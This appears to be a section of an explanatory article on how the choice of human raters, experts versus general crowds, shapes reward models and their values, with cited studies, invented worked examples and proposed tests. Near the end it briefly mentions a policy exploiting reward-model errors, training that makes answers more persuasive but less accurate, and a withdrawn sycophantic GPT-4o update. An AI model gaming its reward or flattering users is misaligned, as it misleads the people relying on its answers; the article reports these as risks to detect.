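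The remaining tens of millions of pairs needed no further human work. A pair could stay without a new judgement if the reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, AI judges decided. A separate reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, provided another check. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. With the curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, higher than any of NVIDIA's standard reward models in the table, which are much larger.

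Liu and colleagues did not compare general raters with experts, but their process suggests a way to use specialists sparingly. Pharmacists could verify a few hundred pairs about medicines, and AI judges could use them as examples when judging many thousands more. But if the verified pairs include nothing about missed doses and the AI judges share the popular mistake, the reward model will probably learn it too. A filter that keeps labels the reward model agrees with will then keep the mistaken ones.

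## Whose values the reward model learns

Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to stay near an ageing father. Answer A encourages taking the job, and answer B encourages staying. Both are well written and factually correct, so an expert has nothing to correct and a developer cannot turn the pair into a gold item. Raters will choose according to how they weigh independence against family duty, and the reward model will learn whatever balance its pool of raters strikes.

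### How a pool's values get in

Recruitment has the most obvious influence. Citing earlier research, Lodoen and Orchard report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that Anthropic's were largely white. Two such pools could easily disagree about the ageing father, even if neither company had considered the question.

Screening then changes the mix of raters, as in the earlier example of a test that cut one group from 40 per cent of applicants to 11 per cent of the pool. Checks on attention can do the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating throughout. These rules are sensible, but if they exclude people reading in a second language more often,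 the reward model will reflect those people's values less.

The guide reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Ali and colleagues told raters that toxic language includes rudeness, so raters who considered blunt speech honest still had to mark it as toxic. The rule for settling disagreements also matters, because a majority vote records a 60/40 split over the job abroad as a plain win for answer A. Routing has a less visible effect, since clinicians who label every health question also decide the parts that are not medical.

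Raters can only express a value if the two answers differ in it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets often take nearly the same stance on contested topics. If both answers recommend taking a job over meeting a family obligation, even a perfectly representative pool of raters cannot teach the model about family duty. A likely cause is that language models vary less in their preferences than people do. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the work behind Community Alignment, a 2025 preference dataset, 21 models showed much less variation in preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. That work therefore proposes ways of sampling more varied answers. Ali and colleagues got variety by telling their model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes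 in patriarchy.

### What 1,095 raters disagreed about

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, nearly all living in the United States or Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings on five-point scales. The answers came from a single set of 1,761, all responding to prompts about gender, so differences in subject are unlikely to explain differences between groups. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases.

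According to the paper's summary, men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times a woman's. The last column below converts each significant odds ratio into shares of people, for an answer on which the comparison group splits evenly.

| Group, and comparison group | Judgement | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the comparison group agree |
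|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black, White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black, White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings. People within a group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A developer who collects "the conservative view" of an answer is therefore averaging ratings from people who often disagree.

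### Models tuned on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on different groups' ratings of one quality did not differ significantly in the other. For example, models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

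Conservative and Black participants gave answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. These participants probably approved of some answers that GPT-4o-mini marks down. If so, a higher score means that a model's answers are closer to what GPT-4o-mini rates as emotionally aware, which may not match everyone's view. The researchers found 85 per cent agreement between GPT-4o-mini and two human experts on 50 answers, but the experts have their own idea of emotional awareness too. The experiment is good evidence that a group's ratings measurably affect a model, but it doesn't show that any group's ratings teach a model to understand emotions better.

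### Keeping every rating

How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement made a bigger difference than which group supplied the ratings. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each tuned model with the untuned one on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
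| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote, a difference of 0.084. That is more than twice the 0.035 gap between models tuned on women's ratings and those tuned on men's. Recording how strongly people felt also helped, as toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale but by 0.198 when the researchers reduced the scale to agree or disagree.

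Keeping every rating may have done better partly because it gives about three training examples per answer instead of one. But averaging also gives only one example per answer, and it did nearly as well. Majority voting was at a particular disadvantage in this case because about three raters choosing among five options often produce no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why voting did little better than picking one rater. Voting could do better with dozens of people answering a yes-or-no question.

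Ali and colleagues found that discarding ratings made the models they tested more toxic. They conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. They did not measure whether minority views survived. Training on every rating preserves the size of a split between groups, but the model still learns a single compromise, which the larger group influences more.

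The study has other limits. One small model without safety training wrote all the answers, and the tuned models had only 1 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the seven tuned models did no better than guessing on a general-knowledge test even before tuning. Only 46 participants were over 60. Because DPO trains no separate reward model, the results show that a policy can learn raters' values, but not how accurately a reward model would learn them.

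### Datasets that record who judged

A developer can study these effects without recruiting new raters if a dataset records who gave each judgement. PRISM, from 2024, contains conversations between language models and people in 75 countries, along with the participants' age, education, religion, region and other characteristics. But Bhatia and colleagues found that many of its 8,100 prompts on value-related subjects were requests for plain facts, such as the current rate of immigration, which limits its use for studying values.

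DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a 2023 dataset, treats disagreement between raters as information about how safe a conversation is. The same approach could be used to compare crowds with experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety specialists call a conversation harmless, but 30 per cent of a diverse crowd and 70 per cent of one ethnic group within it call it harmful. The overall figure looks like ordinary disagreement, but the group's figure is a reason to reread the conversation, because members of that group may have recognised an insult that the specialists did not know. If so, the developer should correct the label. If everyone understood the remark and the groups differ only about how much offence is acceptable, neither side has made a mistake.

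### Whose opinions existing reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle used each reward model to score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely they matched the share of each group that chose each answer.

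How well the opinions matched overall depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, the seven reward models scored between 0.732 and 0.930 for all respondents together, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, tended to be similar across reward models. The rank correlation between them averaged 0.67 across all groups, where 1 would mean an identical order. Americans from the South and people with less formal education were matched best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were matched worst.

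A reward model can closely match the preferences of Southerners with little schooling even if they didn't label its training data. The match is measured by converting the model's scores into percentages, so it also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a group splits 55/45 between two replies, a model that scores the majority's choice 0.2 higher matches the group almost exactly, while a model that scores it 2 higher gives 88/12 and looks like a poor match. Models with small gaps would also tend to match divided groups better than united ones, which may be partly why people with strong political or religious convictions matched poorly. Elle also found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer a reward model away from its social biases, so a developer can't rely on telling it whose preferences to represent.

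### Values that no rater supplied

A reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model, and some of its values come from that pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had put this question to two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, and found that the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

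On 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. On 27 negatively worded questions, such as those about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, which points to the same difference in values. The underlying language models showed this difference before any preference training.

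To test whether preference data would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preference pairs with the same settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between these models and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from another research group still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities, which may have kept the gap open.

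The 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would be well below that threshold, and a set of a few thousand expert labels would be even further below it. The threshold may not apply to other developers. Christian and colleagues trained models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. One-word answers are also very different from advice about an ageing father. A reward model may give "Freedom" a high score and still prefer the answer that recommends staying. Inherited values probably matter most on questions the preference data barely covers, and least on, for example, drug doses if pharmacists have labelled thousands of pairs about them.

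The example answers used to teach a model to follow instructions also carry values. Bhatia and colleagues tuned the same small Llama model on two public collections of such answers, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked its stance on immigration. Tuning on WildChat, whose answers come from an older OpenAI model that tends towards neutrality, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Tuning on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

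Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes these values, but their figures are more mixed. DPO raised the model's support for immigration and for action on climate change by only one or two points, while another method, SimPO, raised it by 18 and 27 points on the same preference data. When the researchers used pairs of answers that took clearly different stances, preference training could reshape the model's values, and the result depended on the method. A developer who wants raters' values to affect the model therefore needs to have them compare answers that take different stances.

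### Experts as a pool with values

An expert panel is also a selected group. Its members have spent years in education, and many earn more than most of the model's users. Doctors and lawyers are licensed under one country's rules, so two panels could disagree about assisted dying largely because the law differs where they practise. Professions also teach habits of judgement. A doctor who could face a complaint for giving risky advice, but not for telling someone to make an appointment, has reason to prefer the cautious answer. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment were a similarly narrow group.

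Ali and colleagues analysed ratings by country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, but not by education or occupation, so their results don't show how much professionals differ from other people. A developer can get a rough idea by giving its experts a few dozen questions from the opinion surveys that Elle used, which record respondents' education and income. The experts' values are less of a concern if they answer much as the public does, but if they answer like affluent graduates, the developer should be careful about letting them decide anything other than factual questions.

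The case for deferring to experts on harm starts from the fact that public opinion doesn't change whether a dose is dangerous. On the missed-dose question, a vote among general raters favoured an answer that could hurt people who had no say in the vote. Experts have also seen outcomes that other raters have to imagine, such as what happens to patients who stop a medicine suddenly. Even questions that sound like matters of taste, such as whether a blunt reply would help someone in crisis, are partly about consequences. If a developer gives everyone's guess equal weight to be fair, the most vulnerable users may face the greatest risk.

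The other side accepts all of this but argues that knowing a choice's consequences doesn't entitle anyone to decide which matter most. In Coyne's terms, a rater's expertise makes their label evidence but doesn't give them authority.

Suppose people with type 2 diabetes ask how to fast during Ramadan. Answer A tells them not to fast, and answer B explains how to fast with less risk and when to stop. In this invented example, physicians estimate that of every 1,000 people who receive answer A, 500 fast anyway and 10 have a serious episode of low blood sugar. Of every 1,000 who receive answer B, all fast and 15 have a serious episode. Answer B leads to five more serious episodes and allows 500 more people to keep a religious obligation. Physicians are qualified to estimate those numbers, but their training doesn't teach them how to weigh the episodes against the obligation. If they only choose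 between the answers, their labels combine the medical estimate with their own view of religious duty, and the developer can't separate the two afterwards.

Letting a representative sample of the public decide creates another problem. In a country where 5 per cent of people are Muslim, 95 per cent of the sample would be judging an obligation they don't share. They have no medical knowledge and, unlike the people asking, bear none of the risk. It is better for physicians to check that an answer describes the risks correctly, and for a panel with many observant Muslims, including some with diabetes, to judge how it should treat the choice. Ali and colleagues similarly argue, in general terms, that expert knowledge should serve democratic inclusion and not replace it.

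### Quotas and weights

In the example of the job abroad, the annotator pool might contain two groups, described here with invented numbers. The larger group supplies 80 per cent of the labels and prefers answer A, taking the job, 70 per cent of the time. The smaller group supplies the other 20 per cent and prefers A only 20 per cent of the time. Together they favour A by 60 to 40. Among the model's users, however, the first group makes up 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent.

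A quota sets the mix of raters at recruitment. If 40 per cent of the labels come from the smaller group, the labels split 50/50 between the two answers and the reward model scores both equally. The main difficulty is finding people. Ali and colleagues aimed for political balance but ended up with 587 participants who leaned liberal and 208 who leaned conservative. Recruiting is harder when the quota combines characteristics. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three political leanings make 120 combinations, so 20 people in each would mean recruiting 2,400. The quota has to apply to labels as well as people, or a few prolific raters can undo it.

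Group weights correct the mix afterwards. Here each label from the smaller group would count double and each label from the larger group 0.75 times, which also gives a 50/50 split. Like extra weight on experts' labels, this makes the result noisier. The 1,000 weighted labels are as informative as about 800 unweighted ones. If the smaller group had supplied only 2 per cent of the labels, they would be as informative as about 120, and a handful of people would represent 40 per cent of users.

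Both methods require someone to decide which groups count, and a pool that matches the population by age and sex may still misrepresent it by religion. They also average the smaller group's preferences with the larger group's. In this example the average is a tie, although 80 per cent of the smaller group would choose the same answer.

### Jury learning

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer trains a model to predict how each rater would judge an answer, using that person's past labels and characteristics, instead of averaging judgements during training. The developer then specifies a jury for each kind of question, and the model predicts its members' votes. A jury of 12 with ten members from the larger group would cast 7.4 votes for answer A on average, and one with six members from each group would cast 5.4. The jury's composition therefore decides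 the verdict, but the developer has to state that composition openly and can change it without collecting new labels. According to Ali and colleagues, modelling individual raters helps recover minority views that a majority vote loses.

The method needs a dataset that identifies raters and contains many labels from each of them. Choosing jurors by characteristics such as religion or politics also requires storing those sensitive details. The method's predictions are least reliable for groups with few raters, which are often the groups it is supposed to protect. When it has little data on a person, it may predict the typical response of their group, and the low agreement Ali and colleagues found within groups suggests that this will often be wrong.

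### Max-min objectives

A max-min objective, as in MaxMin-RLHF (2024), trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. The developer needs a separate reward score for each group and trains the policy to maximize the lowest one. If groups disagree about which of two options an answer should recommend, the highest-scoring answer under this objective might be one that helps the user think through both without recommending either.

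| Answer | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score | Average, weighted 80/20 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | 0.85 | −1.39 | 0.40 | −1.39 |
| B: stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: think it through | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Averaging selects A, while the max-min rule selects C, which both groups prefer to B. Max-min works well in cases like this.

The max-min rule's weakness comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the differences between scores matter. Adding 2 to all of the smaller group's scores wouldn't change the preferences they represent, but the lowest scores would become 0.61 for A, 0 for B and 0.40 for C, and the max-min rule would choose A. The developer therefore has to choose a common reference point before comparing groups, such as giving the starting model's typical answer a score of zero for everyone. The labels don't determine this reference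 point, which can decide the outcome.

Max-min also gives a small group a lot of power over the result. This may be fair when the group would bear most of the harm, but it is dangerous when the group has a fact wrong. If one group believes that doubling a missed dose is safe, the rule could move the policy towards that advice to avoid leaving that group the least satisfied. Max-min is suitable only after experts have removed the unsafe answers.

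### A separate model for each group

The developer could instead train one model per group and give each user the model for theirs. If a single model always recommended the job, 40 per cent of users in a population that matched the original 80/20 pool would get the answer they liked less. Separate models would lower that figure to 28 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent are users who disagree with their own group's majority (30 per cent of the larger group and 20 per cent of the smaller one), and the developer would be wrongly inferring their preferences from their background.

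The developer also has to find out which group each user belongs to. Asking users is more respectful than guessing from their names or writing style, but some will not want to say, and others belong to several groups. Each group's model also needs its own labels. At $2 a label, 20,000 labels per model would cost $40,000 for one model and $400,000 for ten.

Dividing an existing dataset between the groups avoids that cost but weakens the raters' influence. If a developer splits 100,000 pairs among ten groups, each reward model learns from only 10,000. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on so few pairs still differed clearly depending on their base language model. Dividing the data to represent each group more faithfully may therefore produce ten models that get more of their values from the base model than a single shared one would.

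## Testing whether the choice of raters changed the result

Quotas, group weights and separate models are worth paying for only if different raters would have produced a different model. The most direct way to find out is to have general raters and experts judge the same pairs of responses. Few public datasets allow this comparison. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, specialists and general raters labelled different prompts.

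MultiPref is an exception because two general raters and two experts labeled each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trained reward models on the dataset, reports that there were 227 raters in total and that the experts had graduate degrees in a relevant subject.

### Experts and general raters on the same pairs

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), an August preprint, compared the experts' labels in MultiPref with the general raters' labels. Each group had two raters per pair, so it had no majority when they disagreed, and the experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of all pairs. The main analysis therefore used only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two general raters also agreed with each other. The groups' labels differed on 23.6 per cent of these pairs (about 680). The groups preferred opposite answers on 9.2 per cent (about 265), and on the rest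 of the 680, one group preferred an answer while the other called a tie.

Jha treats 9.2 per cent as a minimum, because unanimous pairs are probably easier than average. But the rate depends heavily on how the analysis counts split groups. If a split counts as a tie, the same 265 or so pairs make up 2.5 per cent of the full dataset. If a split group counts as choosing answer A whenever either rater chose A, the rate rises to 29.8 per cent.

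Jha found similar rates in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. Its authors and the experts they recruited judged some of the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5 per cent of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time.

### How much two samples from one group would differ

These rates don't show that expertise caused the differences. Two experts disagree on half the response pairs, so two other experts would sometimes reach a different unanimous verdict from the first two. Jha does not estimate how often this would happen, and MultiPref can't show it directly because the comparison needs four experts to rate the same response pair.

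A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could often make the two groups' labels differ. Suppose experts and general raters have identical preferences. On half the pairs, 80 per cent of people in either group prefer one answer, 4 per cent prefer the other and 16 per cent call a tie. On the other half, the shares are 34, 30 and 36 per cent. These shares are invented, but they roughly reproduce how often, in the real data, raters called a tie, two experts disagreed and both groups were unanimous. Where both groups were unanimous, their labels would still differ on 20 per cent of pairs and name opposite winners on 4 per cent. On these assumptions, chance explains most of the differing labels and nearly half of the opposite winners. If raters called fewer ties, chance could explain more of the opposite winners.

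*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides a direct baseline for MT-Bench by reporting how often two people gave the same label, counting ties.

| Who judged | First question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Two recruited experts | 63% | 67% |
| Two authors | 69% | 67% |
| One author and one expert | 65% | 68% |

Authors agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other, so these figures show no sign that the two groups judged differently. The figures for two authors rest on only 49 votes. The experts were also mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues considered more skilled than crowdworkers, so MT-Bench provides little evidence about how specialists compare with the public.

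Two experts, or two general raters, can disagree without either being careless, for example because one prefers shorter answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined a sample of MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed. Different tastes in length played a part in 38 per cent of these pairs, unclear prompts in 20 per cent, and errors in the answers in only 14 per cent.

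### Why the model ranking stayed the same

Benchmarks average results over many pairs, so raters' disagreements on individual pairs can cancel out. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by win rate, once using experts' labels and once using general raters' labels, and got the same order both times. The six models in MT-Bench also kept their order.

With only six models, there were few chances for two to swap places in the ranking. Changing the group of raters moved a model's win rate in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points apart. Jha estimated that the closest two had a 38 per cent chance of swapping. Jha also drew new random samples from the pairs, and at least one model changed rank in 28 per cent of them. For hypothetical rankings with models spaced evenly over the same range of win rates,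 Jha estimated the chance of at least one swap at 28 per cent for six models, 86 per cent for ten and 99.97 per cent for twenty.

The 0.28 chance of any swap is inconsistent with the 38 per cent chance of one particular swap, since the first can't be lower than the second. The 0.28 assumes even gaps of 4.0 points. With the real gaps, the same method gives about 0.6, so the method's match with the resampling result is weaker support for the larger rankings than it looks. Some of the shift in win rates is also chance, because a new sample of raters from the same group would move them too. But a ranking with many closely matched models is clearly more easily reordered than one with six.

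A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable reward model. Jha did not train any reward models, but conjectures that they inherit the differences between rater groups because they learn from individual pairs. Random differences may largely cancel out in training too, but the reward model will learn systematic ones, like those on the missed-dose question, even when these don't change the ranking.

### AI judges and general raters

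Developers often justify using an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether that agreement depends on which people are chosen. Three open models each judged 2,500 MultiPref pairs twice, once with the answers in each order. The agreement figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with general raters | Gap | Verdict reversed when answers swapped places |
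|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

The lean is less certain than the table suggests. Jha's main analysis, chosen in advance, used all the pairs and found gaps of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, two of which could not be distinguished from zero. An earlier run of the second judge, on half as many pairs, was also inconclusive.

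A judge can agree more often with general raters than with experts because the general raters' labels are less noisy. Suppose both groups have the same preferences, but general raters' labels reflect them 85 per cent of the time and experts' labels 75 per cent. A judge that matches those preferences 80 per cent of the time will agree with general raters on 71 per cent of pairs and with experts on 65 per cent. Jha first offered label noise as the explanation, then withdrew it because the more consistent judges leaned less towards general raters, the opposite of what noise would produce. Three judges are too few to rule noise out, and the preprint does not report how often the two general raters disagreed. Jha's other suggestion, also untested, is that the judges learned crowd tastes from their own preference training.

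An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a larger lean toward lay users. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 per cent of the time and with the psychologists 60 per cent, but with lay users about 80 per cent. Dietitians agreed with each other 75 per cent of the time, and psychologists 72 per cent. GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one and overlooked advice that experts called harmful. With 25 questions in each field, the difference between its agreement with experts and with lay users is only four or five questions.

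The results for GPT-4 on general questions look different. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their experts on 85 per cent of votes and with visitors to Chatbot Arena on 87 per cent, though the two groups judged different questions. Expert-written criteria may also reduce the problem. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several AI judges decided whether answers met such criteria. The two best AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.60 and 0.59 respectively.

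Anyone who claims that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to state which humans and how the developer ran the judge. In Jha's tests, changing only the format of one judge's reply changed its verdict on more than half of 500 pairs, a much bigger effect than the choice of raters had.

### Labelling a shared set

A developer can test its own pool more thoroughly if it stores every label with the rater's code, the kind of rater, the topic and the version of the guide. The reward model's scores can't replace these records. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a standard reward model's scores for two responses could identify the MultiPref pairs on which raters strongly disagreed, and found that it did slightly worse than guessing.

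The developer then draws perhaps 500 pairs at random from the topics it cares about and has both groups label them under the same guide. Two raters from each group per pair are enough to compare individual labels. With four from each, the developer can also compute the baseline for unanimous verdicts that MultiPref lacks. At the invented prices used earlier, $2 for a crowd label and $20 for an expert label, the labels would cost $22,000 with two raters from each group and $44,000 with four.

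Comparing agreement between groups with agreement inside them takes some care. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), experts agreed with each other more than novices did when rating arguments, and agreement across the two groups was lower than among the experts. Part of such a drop can occur even if both groups value the same things, because one inconsistent group lowers agreement with everybody. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, correct for this:

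corrected agreement = kappa between groups / √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2)

A value of 1 means that the groups agree as well as their own consistency allows. When raters in Mexico City and Budapest judged whether faces in the same videos showed awe, kappa was 0.12 within each city and 0.08 between them. The corrected value is 0.69, so most of the low agreement came from the difficulty of the task. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two. Raters in each city shared a view of contentment that differed from the other city's, which a developer would have missed by checking agreement only within each city.

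The gap may also come from a few individuals. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), agreement between annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 under the same guidelines, depending mostly on which of five people had labelled the batch. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) check for this by shuffling the group names among the raters many times, keeping each person's labels together, and recalculating agreement after each shuffle. If the real groups differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The check needs many raters, because there are only 20 ways to divide six people into three experts and three general raters. If experts label some topics more than others, the developer should shuffle within topics.

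### Training on one group and testing on both

The shared set shows whether the groups differ. To see whether that difference carries over to the reward model, the developer trains one reward model on general raters' labels and another on experts' labels, using the same pairs, starting model, settings and number of labels. The developer then tests both models on new pairs labelled by other general raters and experts. MultiPref has the labels for this experiment, but Jha did not run it.

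In this invented result, each figure is the share of 1,000 labels that the reward model predicts correctly.

| Training labels | Tested on general raters | Tested on experts |
|---|---|---|
| General raters | 72% | 61% |
| Experts | 64% | 70% |

Each model does better on labels from the group that trained it, by 8 points in the first column and 9 in the second. The margin of error on each figure is about three points. To see how much the scores depend on the individual raters, the developer can randomly split each group in half and train a model on each half. If the two models from each group score within two points of each other, gaps of 8 and 9 points are good evidence that the groups teach different preferences.

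No preference model can score 100 per cent when raters disagree. Suppose general raters follow a shared preference 75 per cent of the time, and experts do so 80 per cent of the time. The best possible scores are then 75 and 80 per cent. The general model's score of 72 per cent is close to its limit, but the expert model's 70 per cent is 10 points below its own, so more expert labels could help.

Which model is better depends on what the labels are for, so the table alone can't settle the question. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that the data should reflect the preferences of the model's intended audience. By that standard, the first column matters more for tone and clarity. For doses, the second column matters more, and test pairs with verified answers matter even more.

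The developer should therefore make a separate table for each topic. If medicines account for a fifth of the test pairs, the general model's 61 per cent on experts' labels could be an average of 41 per cent on medicines and 66 per cent on everything else. In that case, the developer could fix most of the problem by sending medicine questions to experts, and could keep its general raters for other topics.

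Other results suggest different problems. The figures in this table are also invented and follow the same order as before, with the general model's two scores first.

| General model | Expert model | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72, 71 | 71, 72 | The groups teach nearly the same preferences | Buy the cheaper labels |
| 66, 64 | 70, 73 | General raters' labels are noisier | Compare the cost of more general labels with that of expert ones |
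| 73, 70 | 65, 64 | Experts disagree with each other or interpret the guide differently | Read their reasons before buying more of their labels |
| 53, 52 | 52, 54 | The answers are too alike, the question is unclear or the data contain a fault | Inspect the pairs by hand |

The first result is reassuring only if the groups don't make the same mistake, such as favoring long answers. Gold items in which the correct answer is the shorter one would expose this preference.

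At the same prices, the training labels for such an experiment cost $110,000 if each group labels the same 5,000 pairs once. A developer with a smaller budget can start with the topic on which the shared set showed the largest gap.

### New raters for the trained policy

A difference between reward models may shrink or grow during policy training, so the last test compares the policies. The developer trains one policy with each reward model, keeping both policies equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, one policy's stronger training could explain the result instead of the choice of raters. General raters and experts, none of whom supplied training labels, then compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced each one.

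Suppose each group compares two policies' answers to 400 prompts, and general raters prefer the policy trained on general labels 56 per cent of the time, while experts prefer the one trained on expert labels 65 per cent of the time. The margin of error is about five points, so both preferences are probably real. The experts' reasons matter more than the percentages. If they found wrong doses in the other policy's answers, the developer should use the expert-trained policy for medicine, but a dislike of the chatty tone would only reflect one group's taste.

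Both groups should also compare each policy with the starting model. If general raters prefer the policy but experts find more errors in its answers, training has made it more persuasive but less accurate. If both groups prefer the starting model, the policy has probably exploited errors in the reward model. Raters should be free to report problems they weren't asked about, since OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though users' reactions had looked good.

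AI judges are a poor replacement for people in this test because they may favour one group's preferences and can hide disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed, almost the same rate as on pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1 per cent).

### What to publish about a pool

Jha recommends reporting the rater pool with any figure for how well an AI judge agrees with people, and keeping each annotator's labels. Jha could not use PRISM for the comparison because only one person rated each conversation. Jha also left out HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, because its release contained only combined scores, although Zhang and colleagues had published its individual labels.

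| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What qualified someone as an expert | The word covers licensed dietitians in one study and graduate students in another |
| Number of people and of labels per person, by topic | A few people may have supplied most of the labels on a subject |
| Recruitment, screening, pay and the full guide | Each can change who labels and what they reward |
| Rules for ties and discarded labels | In MultiPref, the rule for split groups moved the rate of opposite winners from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent |
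| Agreement within and between groups | Readers need both to tell a group difference from ordinary disagreement |
| Results for each training group on each test group | One overall accuracy hides whose preferences the model predicts |

Individual labels are the most useful part of such a release, because other researchers can use them to try different rules, but they also carry the greatest privacy risk. Replacing names with codes does little to protect the only paediatric toxicologist in a pool if the file also gives that person's country, age and religion. The developer can publish broader categories, such as "physician", and give the detailed file only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Raters should know how their data will be shared before they start work.
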